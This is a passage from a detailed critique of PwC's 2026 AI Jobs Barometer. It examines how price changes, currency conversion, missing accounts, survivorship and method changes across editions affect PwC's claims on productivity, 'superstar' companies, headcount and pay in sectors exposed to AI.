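If prices in the most exposed sectors had risen only about 1.1% a year faster than in the least exposed ones, that alone would account for the whole 7.7%. A difference of about 1.6% a year would account for the widening since 2022.

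Prices in different parts of the economy have recently diverged by far more than that. FocusEconomics also reports producer prices, roughly what factories, mines and energy companies charge. In the euro area these rose 12.2% in 2021 and 32.7% in 2022, then fell 2.1% in 2023 and 4.2% in 2024 and barely moved in 2025. Between 2022 and 2025 they fell about 6% while consumer prices rose about 10%. A mining company that dug up the same amount of ore with the same staff could have shown rapid productivity growth up to 2022 and a decline afterward on PwC's measure.

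This would help explain why the least exposed group slowed so sharply after 2022, but the measured gap over the whole period could still be too small. Euro-area producer prices were about 40% higher in 2025 than in 2020, compared with about 23% for consumer prices. If the least exposed companies' prices rose as much as producer prices, correctly adjusting for prices would lower their growth more than the other group's, and the most exposed companies' real lead since 2018 would be larger than 7.7%. But the least exposed quarter also contains waste treatment and probably a lot of construction and warehousing, whose prices don't necessarily follow the price of ore or gas.

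So the widening since 2022 is the part of PwC's result most likely to include a large price effect. PwC could test this by adjusting each sector's revenue with the industry price indices that many statistical offices publish.

### Exchange rates

PwC gives its revenue threshold and its limits for plausible pay per employee in dollars, so it presumably worked with dollar figures throughout. It doesn't say how it converted other currencies.

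The method of currency conversion can affect the result for any one country. For example, a Japanese company might have revenue of ¥22 million per employee in both 2018 and 2025. That is $200,000 at 110 yen to the dollar and about $147,000 at 150, and the yen fell by roughly this much over the period. At each year's exchange rate, the company's revenue per employee would appear to fall 27%, even though its business hadn't changed. If PwC used one fixed exchange rate for all years, the company would correctly show no change.

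Exchange rates also interact with inflation. A company in a country with high inflation may double its prices and its revenue in local currency, but if the currency loses half its value, its revenue in dollars stays the same. Using a fixed exchange rate would remove the distortion from currency swings, but the company would then appear to have doubled its productivity just by raising prices.

Exchange-rate movements, like general inflation, change the growth figures but not the relative lead if they affect both groups equally. That requires the two groups to have a similar mix of countries, and there is no particular reason to expect this. If American insurers and banks make up much of the most exposed group, and the least exposed group has more companies from countries whose currencies fell, converting at each year's rate would widen the gap. PwC gives the number of job ads it used from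 every country but not the number of companies. Comparing the groups separately within each large country would avoid nearly all of this problem. Given the OECD paper's warning about using Orbis to compare countries, it would be better to check whether the same gap appears within each country than to rank the countries.

### Missing accounts for 2025

Where a company had no figures for 2025, PwC used its 2024 figures. PwC published the study in June 2026, when many companies may not have filed their 2025 accounts, but it doesn't report how often it made this substitution.

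A company with substituted figures necessarily shows no growth in 2025. If the same share of companies in each group had missing accounts, the substitution would make both growth rates for 2025 too low and the gap between them too small, which would work against PwC's conclusion.

If the share of companies with missing 2025 accounts differed between the groups, the gap in growth could be either overstated or understated. The least exposed group's productivity grew only 0.9% in 2025. If companies with nothing newer than 2024 accounted for half of that group's revenue and staff, the other half would have grown about 1.8%, and a good part of the apparent slowdown would come from late accounts. The most exposed group could equally have had more missing accounts, and its true growth in 2025 would then be higher than 3.6%.

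The 2024 comparison is safer to quote because 2025 is the only year for which PwC's data is incomplete. By 2024, the most exposed companies had grown 28.8% and the least exposed 22.9%, a relative lead of 4.8%. The further widening in 2025 may well be real, but more than half of the increase in the gap since 2022 (3.6 of 6.4 points) depends on that year's incomplete data.

### Companies that closed, and companies that shrank

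The sample includes only companies with figures at both ends of the period, so it leaves out those that went bankrupt in between. Companies usually do badly before they close, so leaving them out makes the overall results look better. Mergers have a less predictable effect. If an insurer bought a rival in 2021, the rival's revenue and staff would be included in the buyer's figures for 2025 but not for 2018.

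PwC acknowledges the survivorship bias and adds that companies with consistent data may be larger, more formal or better-performing than businesses in general. It recommends focusing on the difference between the two groups rather than on their growth rates. PwC's note is about headcount, but the productivity figures leave out the same companies.

This is good advice if survivorship raised both groups' growth by the same proportion. Imagine two sectors, each with ten companies of equal size. In both sectors, revenue per employee rises by 30% at eight companies and falls by 20% at the other two, so the whole sector grows by 20%. In the first sector, the two weak companies close. In the second, governments or patient owners keep them open. A study of survivors would find growth of 30% in the first sector and 20% in the second, even though the two sectors had identical records until the closures.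 That gap is slightly larger than the one PwC found.

PwC's documents don't show whether weak companies closed more often in the exposed sectors or in the others. PwC could report how many companies in each group had accounts in 2018 and what share still had them in 2025. If the shares were similar, survivorship would be a much less likely explanation for the gap.

The revenue threshold could create a similar bias, depending on when PwC applied it. PwC says only that it started with companies with annual revenue of at least $50 million, without giving the year. Consider three companies with 200 employees each:

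| Company | Revenue in 2018 | Revenue in 2025 | In the sample if the threshold applies to 2018? | In the sample if it applies to 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | $60 million | No | Yes |
| B | $60 million | $40 million | Yes | No |
| C | $60 million | $60 million | Yes | Yes |

If headcounts don't change, a threshold based on 2025 revenue keeps A and C, whose combined revenue per employee rose 20%. A threshold based on 2018 revenue keeps B and C, whose combined figure fell 17%. The combined figure for all three companies didn't change. A list of large companies downloaded from a database will often contain the ones that are large now, which would favour companies that grew. Inflation adds to the effect, since $50 million in 2025 had the buying power of about $39 million in 2018.

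The sample seems to lean toward companies that grew. Headcount rose 52% in the most exposed group and 36% in the least exposed. If PwC pooled the totals, these figures and the rise in revenue per employee imply that total revenue rose about 103% in the most exposed group and 69% in the least exposed. Doubling revenue in seven years is very fast for big companies that already existed in 2018. Acquisitions could account for some of the growth, but so could a sample that left out companies that shrank or closed.

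Whether the $50 million revenue threshold affects the gap also depends on how PwC combined the companies. Only companies near the threshold can cross it with an ordinary change in revenue, and they have little weight in a pooled total dominated by the largest companies. In an average of growth rates, they would count as much as the largest companies, and the bias could be large. It would be larger still in sectors where some companies grow very quickly and others collapse, because the threshold would keep the fast-growing companies and drop the collapsing ones. If the most exposed sectors are like that, as software has often been, a threshold based on recent revenue would raise their growth more than the other group's and exaggerate the gap. Choosing companies by their 2018 revenue would prevent this.

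## How the result differs from PwC's 2024 and 2025 reports

PwC has published the Barometer three times, and each time it has reported faster productivity growth where exposure to AI is higher. Growth there was almost five times as fast in the 2024 edition, three times as fast in 2025 and 1.4 times as fast in 2026. But PwC changed its data or its method each time, so the three numbers don't form a trend.

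| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | OECD sector statistics | Orbis company accounts | Orbis company accounts |
| Measure | Value added per person employed | Revenue per employee | Revenue per employee |
| Period | 2018–2022 | 2018–2024 | 2018–2025 |
| Exposure index | Felten and colleagues' original | Felten and colleagues' original | PwC's new version, with British employment data |
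| Coverage | 6 sectors | 38,388 companies | 52,274 companies |
| Method | Average growth of three more exposed and three less exposed sectors | Growth of each industry, compared by quarter of industries | Revenue and staff pooled by quarter of companies |
| Growth, most against least exposed | 4.3% against 0.9% | 27.0% against 8.5% | 33.5% against 24.0% |
| Headline | 4.8 times higher | 3 times higher | 40% higher (1.4 times) |
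| Relative lead of the more exposed group | 3.4% | 17.1% | 7.7% |

The edition with the most dramatic headline has the smallest relative lead in the last row, which compares levels instead of growth rates.

The figure of 4.8 in the first bullet point of PwC's press release, *AI-exposed sectors experience productivity surge as AI jobs climb* (2024), is the ratio of two small growth rates in its *2024 AI Jobs Barometer* (2024). PwC measured productivity as value added per person employed, using OECD data that had usable figures for only six sectors. Productivity grew 4.3% on average over four years in the three sectors more exposed to AI (financial services, information technology and professional services) and 0.9% in the other three (construction, manufacturing, and a combined sector of retail, food services and transport).

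If the less exposed sectors had grown 1.9% instead of 0.9%, the headline figure would have been 2.3 times. That one-percentage-point difference is small compared with the variation in the data, since PwC's chart of each sector in each country needed a scale from −20% to 30%.

The 2024 edition had the best measure of the three, because outsourcing can't artificially raise value added. The OECD figures are also almost certainly adjusted for inflation, since American consumer prices rose 16.5% over the same four years.

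PwC switched to revenue per employee in 2025. In that edition PwC recommended the new measure as one that "goes straight to a company's bottom line". (Revenue is the top line. The bottom line is profit.)

### The same years in different editions

The 2025 and 2026 editions both use Orbis and revenue per employee, and both have growth figures for 2018 to 2022, 2023 and 2024. One would expect them to agree roughly, but they don't:

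| Growth from 2018 to | 2025 edition, least exposed | 2025 edition, most exposed | Relative lead | 2026 edition, least exposed | 2026 edition, most exposed | Relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9.9% | 7.3% | −2.4% | 18.7% | 21.8% | 2.6% |
| 2023 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 5.5% | 20.4% | 23.7% | 2.7% |
| 2024 | 8.5% | 27.0% | 17.1% | 22.9% | 28.8% | 4.8% |

The 2026 headline is smaller because PwC's figures for earlier years changed, not because the report added another year of data. For 2018–2024, productivity in the most exposed group grew 3.2 times as fast as in the least exposed group in the 2025 edition, and 1.3 times as fast in the 2026 edition. Nearly all the revision is in the least exposed group, whose growth figure went from 8.5% to 22.9%. The most exposed group's figure went from 27.0% to 28.8%.

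The 2026 report reverses the order of the two groups for 2018–2022, which matters more because PwC based its 2025 account of AI on the earlier order. PwC said in 2025 that the industries most able to use AI went "from productivity laggards to leaders" in the two years after ChatGPT's release, "suggesting that investments in AI are paying off". In the 2026 figures, the exposed companies were already ahead in 2022 rather than behind.

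The editions differ most for the years after ChatGPT's release, when generative AI could most plausibly have affected growth. In the 2025 edition, the most exposed group gained about 20% on the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with about 2% in the 2026 edition.

The headline of the press release for PwC's *2025 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2025) linked AI to a "fourfold increase in productivity growth". The fourfold figure compares productivity growth in the most exposed industries of 7% in 2018–2022 with 27% in 2018–2024 (PwC, 2025). The comparison is faulty because the first period lasts four years and the second six. An industry growing at a steady 2% a year would show 8.2% growth after four years and 12.6% after six.

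In this case the error made PwC's finding look weaker than it was. The 2025 edition's figures imply that productivity in the most exposed industries grew 1.8% a year up to 2022 and 8.8% a year afterward, almost five times as fast. But the 2026 figures imply that productivity growth at the most exposed companies slowed after 2022, from 5.1% a year to 2.8% a year over the next two years.

The 2024 edition gives a third estimate for 2018–2022, which puts the exposed sectors 3.4% ahead. PwC's successive reports have therefore put these sectors ahead, then behind, then ahead again over the same four years. The figures could all be right, since value added per person and revenue per employee can move differently. PwC's interpretations are harder to reconcile. In 2024, PwC suggested that AI was raising productivity "right now", based on a lead that the exposed sectors had built up by 2022. A year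 later, it described the exposed industries as lagging until 2022 and credited AI with the reversal.

PwC wrote in 2024 that if AI was raising productivity, the stronger growth of the exposed sectors should continue or accelerate in 2023. The exposed group easily met this test in the 2025 edition, going from 2.4% behind to 5.5% ahead in a single year. In the 2026 edition its lead went from 2.6% to 2.7%, which meets the test only in that the lead didn't shrink.

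### What could have changed the figures

PwC made at least four changes between the 2025 and 2026 editions that could have affected the result. It used a new exposure index and a different sample, and it changed how it combined companies and treated extreme values.

The new index, which uses British employment weights, probably moved some companies into different quarters. If a fast-growing industry moved from the top quarter to the bottom, growth would fall in the top quarter and rise in the bottom. PwC hasn't published a list of industries for either edition that would show which ones moved.

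The change of index probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The 2025 edition gave growth for all four quarters of industries, from least to most exposed, as 8.5%, 14.3%, 15.7% and 27.0%, an average of 16.4%. Sorting the same industries into different quarters should leave that average roughly unchanged. In the 2026 edition, the bottom and top quarters grew 22.9% and 28.8% over the same period, so the middle two would have to average only about 7% to keep the overall average at 16.4%. It would be strange for growth to be slowest at medium exposure, so it seems more likely that one of the other changes raised measured growth across most of the sample.

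PwC could settle this by publishing the 2026 figures for the middle quarters, which it left out. Without them, nobody outside PwC can tell whether growth still rises at every step from the least exposed quarter to the most exposed, as it did in the 2025 edition. A rise at every step is better evidence of a relationship than a difference between the least and most exposed quarters alone.

The sample changed in ways that are hard to follow. For the 2025 edition, PwC started with 280,955 companies that had at least $50 million in revenue and kept 14% of them. For 2026, it started with about half as many companies, using the same revenue threshold, but ended up with 36% more usable ones. The 2025 chart covers the 14 countries with enough data, and PwC describes no such limit for 2026. If the added companies are in countries with higher inflation or faster growth, they would raise the figures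 for both groups, especially the group that contains more of them.

Late accounts may also explain part of the difference. PwC published the 2025 edition in June 2025, when many companies wouldn't yet have filed their 2024 accounts, and the exposed group's lead in that edition jumped from 5.5% to 17.1% in 2024. A year later, the 2024 accounts would have been far more complete. Late accounts can't explain why the two editions also disagree about 2022.

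The change in how PwC combined companies is a more likely explanation for the large rise in the least exposed group. In 2025, PwC added up revenue and staff within each industry, calculated that industry's growth, and compared the top and bottom quarters of industries. It doesn't explain how it combined the industries in a quarter, but a simple average seems likely. Any industry with at least five companies qualified, so a simple average would count a very small industry as much as a very large one. In 2026, according to the formula in its methods document, PwC added up revenue and staff for each quarter of companies as a whole.

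Suppose the least exposed quarter contains only mining and waste treatment, with equal numbers of staff. Mining's revenue per employee is $1 million and grows 30%, while waste treatment's is $200,000 and doesn't grow. The two growth rates average 15%, but pooling the industries gives 25% because most of the revenue is in mining. Commodity producers often have high revenue per employee, and their prices rose sharply up to 2022, so pooling could well have raised the least exposed group's growth.

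In the most exposed group, pooling could have the opposite effect. For example, if revenue per employee grows 10% in an industry with 500,000 employees and doubles in a software industry with 5,000, and both start at the same level, the average of their growth rates is 55%, but the pooled figure is only 11%. An average of industries would exaggerate the exposed group's growth if that growth came mostly from a few small industries. This might explain why the 2025 edition shows such a sharp acceleration after 2022, but it doesn't explain why that edition's figure for 2022 is so low.

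The treatment of extreme values probably matters least. In 2025, PwC used Rosner's test, which picks out the most extreme values one at a time, up to a maximum the user sets. PwC chose a maximum of 100 after looking at the distribution of growth rates, and it removed exactly 100 companies, so the limit may have determined how many were removed. In 2026, it capped extreme growth rates and kept the companies. Revenue per employee can't fall by more than 100% but can rise by 1,000%, so most of the 100 were probably fast growers. Removing them would have lowered the growth reported in 2025, perhaps mainly in the most exposed group. But 100 companies out of more than 38,000 could make a big difference only if some were in industries with only a few companies.

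All of this is inference, because PwC hasn't published a calculation that separates the effects. It could separate them by starting with the 2025 method and changing one thing at a time.

The dates in PwC's 2025 documents are also inconsistent. The methods document describes calculating growth from 2018 to 2023 throughout, although one row of its table of filters refers to 2019 and 2023. The charts in the main report run to 2024. The most likely explanation is that someone updated the charts and forgot the text. But the dates determine which years of accounts a company needed to stay in the sample, so an outsider couldn't reproduce the 27.0% from the published instructions.

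### PwC's explanation

PwC's 2026 report, slide deck and methods document don't mention the change in its productivity result. PwC does explain why it updated the index, and it describes the new scores as "a comparable, up-to-date measure".

PwC's 2026 report compares editions on subjects other than productivity. It refers to the previous year's findings on automatable jobs and on the extra pay for AI skills. It also charts how much faster the required skills are changing in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, with figures of 25%, 66% and 116% for successive years, the first two of which match the headlines of the 2024 and 2025 editions. A similar chart of the productivity headlines would run from 4.8 to 3.2 to 1.4. That chart would be misleading because the methods changed, but readers who remember "three times higher" from 2025 deserve some explanation of what happened to that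 figure.

### How far the editions agree

The more exposed group has faster productivity growth in all three editions, which is some evidence for the 2026 finding. The 2024 edition gives the strongest support because its data come from national statistics instead of Orbis, so it doesn't share the problems of missing accounts and failed companies.

The 2024 and 2026 editions also roughly agree on the size of the exposed group's lead. Spread over the whole period, it is about 0.8% a year in the 2024 edition and 1.1% in the 2026 edition, against 2.7% in the 2025 edition. For 2018–2022 alone, the lead is 3.4% in the 2024 edition and 2.6% in the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition looks like the outlier, and "three times higher" is the least trustworthy PwC figure. Some of the agreement may be luck, though, because the 2024 edition compares six broad sectors and the 2026 edition compares 52,274 companies.

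PwC calculated the lead twice from the same database, for the same six years, and got 17.1% and 4.8%. The difference is larger than the 7.7% lead it reported for 2018–2025. Other reasonable choices in the calculation might produce a lead of 2% or 12%, and PwC gives no range.

The 2024 and 2026 editions agree about a period that ended a month after ChatGPT's release, which is also awkward for PwC's argument. Only the two Orbis editions can be compared for the years since then, and their estimates of the exposed group's gain by 2024 differ by a factor of about nine.

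## The "superstar" companies and the 163% figure

PwC's largest productivity figure is 163%, the average growth in revenue per employee since 2018 at its "superstar" companies. These are the fastest-growing fifth, by that measure, of the quarter of its sample most exposed to AI. That group has about 13,000 companies, so roughly 2,600 are superstars.

PwC chose these companies because they had grown fast, so we learn little from their fast growth. The top fifth of any group ranked by growth will beat the group's average, and PwC could use the same method to find "superstars" among waste companies or among insurers in the 1990s. The size of the gap depends on how much the companies' growth varies, for whatever reason. AI may be one of the reasons, but the calculation can't show how much it contributes.

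Several news outlets misread the figure, and PwC's own wording was unclear. Its press release attributed the 163% to "super-star companies" that were "most exposed to AI", a phrase that Cyprus Mail's *AI creates a two track global labour market says PwC* (2026) repeats. Mousicos left the superstars out of the headline, although the most exposed companies as a whole grew only 33.5%. The trade magazine APAC Outlook attributes the 163% to "the top 20% of AI-exposed organisations", as if PwC had ranked companies by exposure. All the companies in an industry have the same exposure score, so the superstars are no more exposed than their direct competitors.

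In its full report, PwC calls the superstars "the most productive fifth" of the exposed group, which is also wrong. A company that took in $2 million per employee in 2018 and raised that by 10% would be among the most productive but wouldn't qualify, while one that went from $50,000 to $150,000 per employee would.

### How much growth ordinary variation produces

A simple model shows what to expect if nothing special is happening at the top. Divide each company's revenue per employee in 2025 by its figure for 2018 to get its growth factor, and suppose that the growth factors follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The average growth factor of the top fifth is then

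$$T=M\,\frac{\Phi(\sigma-0.842)}{0.2}$$

Here $M$ is the average growth factor of the whole group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the growth factors. $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and 0.842 is the point with one fifth of the curve above it.

For the most exposed group, $M$ is 1.335. A spread of about 0.57 gives a $T$ of 2.63, or growth of 163%. So random differences between companies are enough to produce PwC's figure, if they are this large. The same spread in the least exposed group, where $M$ is 1.24, produces superstars too:

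| In the model | Least exposed | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth | 24% | 33.5% |
| Growth of the middle company | 5% | 13% |
| Growth needed to reach the top fifth | 70% | 84% |
| Average growth of the top fifth | 144% | 163% |

In this model, the exposed superstars end up 7.7% ahead of the unexposed ones, exactly the lead the exposed group has as a whole. The 163% therefore adds no new information about AI. PwC stresses that its superstars grew five times as fast as the exposed group overall, but in the model the least exposed superstars grow six times as fast as their own group.

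PwC gives no top-fifth figure for the least exposed companies, though it would be easy to calculate from the same data and is the comparison that matters. If the least exposed superstars grew 144%, the ordinary gap between the groups would explain the difference. If they grew only 80%, something would be raising growth particularly among the top exposed companies, and AI would be a plausible cause.

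In the model, 33.5% is the simple average of the companies' growth rates. That is doubtful, because the superstars alone would then account for 32.6 of the 33.5 points (a fifth of 163), and the other four-fifths of the exposed companies would have grown only about 1% on average in seven years, before inflation. PwC more likely pooled the companies' revenue and staff for the 33.5% and took a simple average for the 163%, and the superstars are probably smaller than the other companies. If the superstars had a tenth of the group's revenue in 2018 and headcounts stayed the same, the rest of the group would have grown about 19%.

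In that case the average growth rate of the exposed companies would be closer to 50% than to 33.5%. With an average of 50%, a spread of 0.46 is enough to produce the superstars, compared with 0.57 for an average of 33.5%. The model also becomes more realistic. With the lower average and wider spread, about 41% of exposed companies would have had lower revenue per employee in 2025 than in 2018, which seems like a lot when prices were rising. With the higher average and narrower spread, it is about a quarter.

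PwC's cap on extreme growth rates makes little difference to the original model, raising the spread it requires from 0.57 to about 0.59. The cap does make the 163% more credible, because a handful of absurd values can't have produced it.

### How much companies really vary

If a company's growth in one year doesn't depend on its growth in the year before, the spread grows in proportion to the square root of the number of years. A spread of 0.57 over seven years then requires a spread of about 0.22 in a single year.

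The best evidence on whether this is realistic comes from Orbis data. Yang, Heinrich and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring productivity dispersion*, studied about 9 million European companies from 2006 to 2015, using value added per employee, adjusted for inflation. They found that both the level of productivity and its yearly change have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. They warn against automatically treating extreme values as errors, since a sample of this kind should contain them.

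Yang and colleagues don't give the spread in the form the model needs, but they report how well their curves fit the yearly growth rates. A rough calculation from those fits puts the spread at no less than about 0.23 in Germany, 0.32 in France and 0.35 in Britain. (The fit of a good curve reflects how widely the data are scattered, and for a given amount of scatter in this sense, a bell curve has the smallest standard deviation.)

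These are all above 0.22, though they aren't directly comparable with PwC's data. Value added varies more than revenue because it is what remains after a company has paid its suppliers. Many of the European companies are also far smaller than PwC's, and a company that has an unusually good year often falls back in the next, so the spread over seven years is smaller than the square-root rule suggests. But France's 0.32 would become about 0.85 over seven years under that rule, so a spread of 0.57 is quite plausible even after allowing for these differences. Only PwC can say what the spread was in its own sample.

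Selecting companies by growth also picks up some whose revenue per employee rose for incidental reasons. If a company moves 62% of its staff to a sister company and keeps the same revenue, its revenue per employee rises 163%. This can't be the usual explanation, since headcount at the superstars grew 44% on average. A company that had a terrible 2018 could qualify just by recovering. So could a company in a country where prices rose 163%, if PwC converted currencies at a fixed rate.

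PwC could separate luck from lasting success by choosing the superstars on their growth from 2018 to 2022 and then measuring their growth from 2022 to 2025. Companies that were just lucky would grow about as fast as everyone else in the second period. If the superstars kept growing faster, it would be worth finding out what they do differently.

### PwC's AI performance study

PwC answers that question with data from a different set of companies. In the full report, under the heading "What superstars do differently", it uses its AI performance study, a survey released on 13 April 2026 with the press release *AI Performance survey April 2026* (2026).

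PwC's *Want ROI from AI?* is based on a survey of 1,217 senior executives in 25 sectors, conducted in October and November 2025. Of their companies, 91% were publicly listed and 76% had revenue of at least $1 billion. PwC used the answers to measure each company's "AI-driven performance", meaning the revenue and the efficiency or cost gains attributable to AI, compared with the median for its sector. It also combined the answers on 60 management and investment practices into an index of "AI fitness". These practices included whether the company redesigns its workflows around AI and whether its staff trust AI's output.

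The best-known result is that 20% of the companies captured 74% of the gains from AI. PwC doesn't explain how it calculated the 74%. PwC's *How leading companies generate ROI from AI* (2026) calls the 20% "the top 20%", so this group too seems to consist of the companies with the best results. The split is very uneven, even allowing for the fact that any top fifth will have more than a fifth of the gains, and it fits the common complaint that most AI projects don't pay off. The figure applies only to the companies in the survey, but the headline of the April press release refers to three-quarters of "AI's economic gains".

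PwC's other main figure is that the 20% of companies with the highest AI fitness had 7.2 times the AI-driven performance of the rest. The fittest companies scored 15.7 and the others averaged 2.2, where each score is a difference in percentage points from the median. A ratio of two such differences isn't very meaningful. If the others had averaged 0.2, the ratio would have been nearly 80, although the gap would have grown by only two points. The actual gap of 13.5 points is a clearer comparison.

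According to PwC, the strongest factor was using AI to pursue growth where industries are converging, for example when carmakers and healthcare providers work together on cars that monitor the driver's health. The companies with the best AI-driven performance were 2.6 times as likely as others to report that AI had helped transform their business model.

Unlike the company accounts, the survey covers AI use. But each executive reported both the practices and the results. An executive who is enthusiastic about AI may answer both sets of questions generously, which would create a link between fitness and performance even if the practices made no difference. It is also hard to know how much of a company's revenue is due to AI.

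PwC has published nothing to show that the survey's leaders and the superstars are the same companies, which is a bigger problem for the Barometer. The top fifth of the survey is about 243 companies, so even if all of them were superstars, they would be less than a tenth of the 2,600. PwC also chose the two groups in different ways. The superstars come only from highly exposed sectors, which exclude mining, and qualified on seven years of growth in revenue per employee, from any cause. The survey's leaders come from all 25 sectors, including mining, and qualified on gains that their executives credited to AI.

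PwC also quotes the survey selectively. To support its view that AI may be a "job expander", PwC reports in the Barometer that 32% of the leaders expect to increase headcount by 5% or more. It leaves out the survey report's finding that 48% of the leaders expect AI to reduce headcount by at least 5%.

### Superstar firms in economics

The idea that a few companies are pulling away from the rest is much older than PwC's study and has serious evidence behind it. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) summarises the best-known paper, by Autor and colleagues (2020), who found that sales in American industries were becoming concentrated in fewer companies while the share of income going to workers fell. They argue that technology helps the most productive companies serve huge markets with relatively few workers. The industries that became most concentrated had the fastest productivity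 growth and the largest falls in workers' share of income.

They also had the highest markups, the margin of price over cost, and higher prices raise PwC's measure too.

But Autor's superstars are companies with a large and growing share of their market, while PwC's can be any size above its revenue threshold and may not be ahead in revenue per employee. Suppose the typical architecture practice takes in $200,000 per employee. A practice that went from $50,000 to $131,500 has grown 163%, which makes it a superstar by PwC's definition, though it is still well behind. PwC describes the superstars in its press release as "pulling ahead significantly", but it hasn't published their revenue per employee in either year, so some of them may be catching up.

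Other studies directly measure the productivity gap between leading and lagging companies. Andrews and colleagues (2016) at the OECD found that it had widened. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) found growing differences in output per worker between American businesses in the same industry. They also found that businesses had become less responsive to changes in their own productivity, which slows the movement of jobs between companies. In official statistics on American manufacturing, Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues found "enormous differences" in productivity between establishments in the same industry, and these differences grew from 1997 to 2016.

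Not everyone agrees that the gap has widened. Yang and colleagues found that in Europe's largest economies, the gap between high and low performers grew between 2006 and 2015 when measured in logarithms, which compare companies proportionally, but shrank slightly when measured in euros per employee. Using logarithms also meant leaving out the 5% of companies whose value added was negative.

All of these studies use data from before ChatGPT, when large and possibly widening gaps between companies were already normal. The existence of a group of very fast growers in 2025 therefore isn't in itself a sign that AI caused their growth.

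### Whether AI widens the gap

AI could still widen the gaps. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* argues that companies with a lot of data can keep improving their AI models, while latecomers have little to start from. Hiring may also contribute. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that the top companies are hiring a rising share of the AI specialists who change jobs, and are becoming more central to the network of job moves through which knowledge of AI spreads. It doesn't show that these companies became more productive as a result.

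The same job moves could narrow the gap, since a specialist who leaves a leading company takes some of its know-how along. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) studies this kind of spread and presents companies with flat, lean organisations as its main drivers. Superstar companies can take customers from other companies, but doing business with them may also help those companies catch up. *Superstars or Super-Villains?* (2025) describes research on Belgian companies between 2002 and 2014, which found that companies became more productive when they formed strong relationships with superstar firms.

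The most direct check on PwC's account is *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which uses the same measure, revenue per employee. It compares large listed American companies with different levels of AI adoption from 2016 to 2025, and finds that the deeper adopters don't consistently have higher revenue per employee. The study suggests that the gains may not have arrived yet, or that outside the technology sector, companies whose staff are already less productive may find AI more attractive. It compares levels rather than growth, so the deeper adopters could have been improving faster from a lower start. But if AI had already produced many superstars among big companies, one would expect some sign of it in these figures.

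## Hiring and pay at the exposed companies

A company can raise its revenue per employee simply by cutting staff, but the most exposed companies expanded. Their combined headcount grew 52.2% between 2018 and 2025, against 35.7% at the least exposed companies, according to PwC's slide deck. Staff cost per employee, PwC's measure of pay, also rose faster:

| Growth since 2018, to | Headcount, least exposed | Headcount, most exposed | Staff cost per employee, least exposed | Staff cost per employee, most exposed |
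|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 23.3% | 26.7% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| 2023 | 29.5% | 35.2% | 14.1% | 17.7% |
| 2024 | 35.5% | 45.6% | 15.8% | 19.1% |
| 2025 | 35.7% | 52.2% | 16.6% | 24.4% |

If these figures are pooled totals, multiplying headcount by revenue per employee gives revenue growth of about 103% at the most exposed companies and 68% at the least exposed. In both groups, roughly three-fifths of the growth came from added employees and the rest from higher revenue per employee (measured in logarithms, so that the two parts add up).

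In the introduction to its full report, PwC writes that headcount growth at the most exposed companies is "double" that at the least exposed. Over the whole period, growth was about one and a half times as high. "Double" fits 2022 to 2025, when headcount grew 20% at the most exposed companies and 10% at the least exposed, but PwC gives no dates for the claim and uses a 2018 baseline in the next sentence.

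Headcount at the least exposed companies rose 5.0% in 2023 and 4.6% in 2024, but only 0.1% in 2025. Their pay per employee rose 0.7% in 2025, and their revenue per employee 0.9%. These companies may have had a bad year, or many of them may not have had 2025 accounts yet, in which case PwC reused their 2024 figures and all three growth rates would stall. More than a third of the headcount gap opened in 2025, so the 2024 figures, 45.6% and 35.5%, are safer to use here too.

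### Closures and acquisitions

In its note on survivorship bias, PwC warns that the company data are "not intended to represent economy-wide employment growth". Suppose two insurers each employ 1,000 people. If one closes and the other hires 300 of the people who lost their jobs, headcount at the surviving company rises 30%, while total employment across the two falls 35%.

American payroll records have the same problem. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed employers that stayed in its data throughout and found that they added jobs faster than national statistics show for employers in general.

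PwC also doesn't describe any adjustment for acquisitions. If an insurer with 10,000 employees buys a rival with 5,000, it increases its headcount by half without creating a job. The purchase affects productivity much less, because the buyer gains revenue along with the staff. If both insurers took in $400,000 per employee, the combined company still does. The headcount result is therefore less reliable than the productivity result, and the headcount gap between the groups could partly reflect more frequent takeovers in the exposed sectors.

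### Pay

Staff cost per employee rose more at the most exposed companies than at the least exposed, and by 2025 it was 6.7% ahead in relative terms. PwC's chart title suggests that the most exposed companies are sharing their gains with workers. But American consumer prices rose 28.2% over the same seven years. Roughly adjusted for that inflation, staff cost per employee fell about 3% at the most exposed companies and 9% at the least exposed.

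Pay also rose more slowly than revenue per employee in both groups. If staff costs were 20% of revenue in 2018, at these growth rates they would have fallen to about 18.6% by 2025 at the most exposed companies and 18.8% at the least exposed. These estimates are approximate because the pay figures cover 38,961 companies and the productivity figures cover 52,274.

Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If an accounting firm has ten juniors on $40,000 and ten senior staff on $100,000, its average pay is $70,000. If five juniors leave and the firm replaces them with senior staff, the average rises 21%, to $85,000. A company that hires fewer beginners will therefore appear to pay better on PwC's measure.

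Data on individual workers show a much smaller pay advantage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew a little more slowly in the more exposed jobs. Their figures leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in finance and technology, so PwC's staff costs may include some gains that base pay doesn't.

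The "superstar" companies, chosen for their fast growth in revenue per employee, raised staff cost per employee by 68%. PwC takes this as a sign that productivity gains from AI are contributing to higher pay. But both measures divide by headcount, so an undercount raises both. If a company with 1,000 employees appears in the database with 600 in 2025, its revenue and pay per employee both seem to rise 67%. Errors like this also make a company more likely to qualify as a superstar.

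Superstars' headcount grew 44%, more slowly than their group's. Yet in the full report, PwC singles them out as companies that seem to use AI to fuel growth and hiring, not just to save money. The slower growth is not evidence that they replaced people with AI, because choosing companies by revenue per employee favours those that hired less.

### Entry-level job ads

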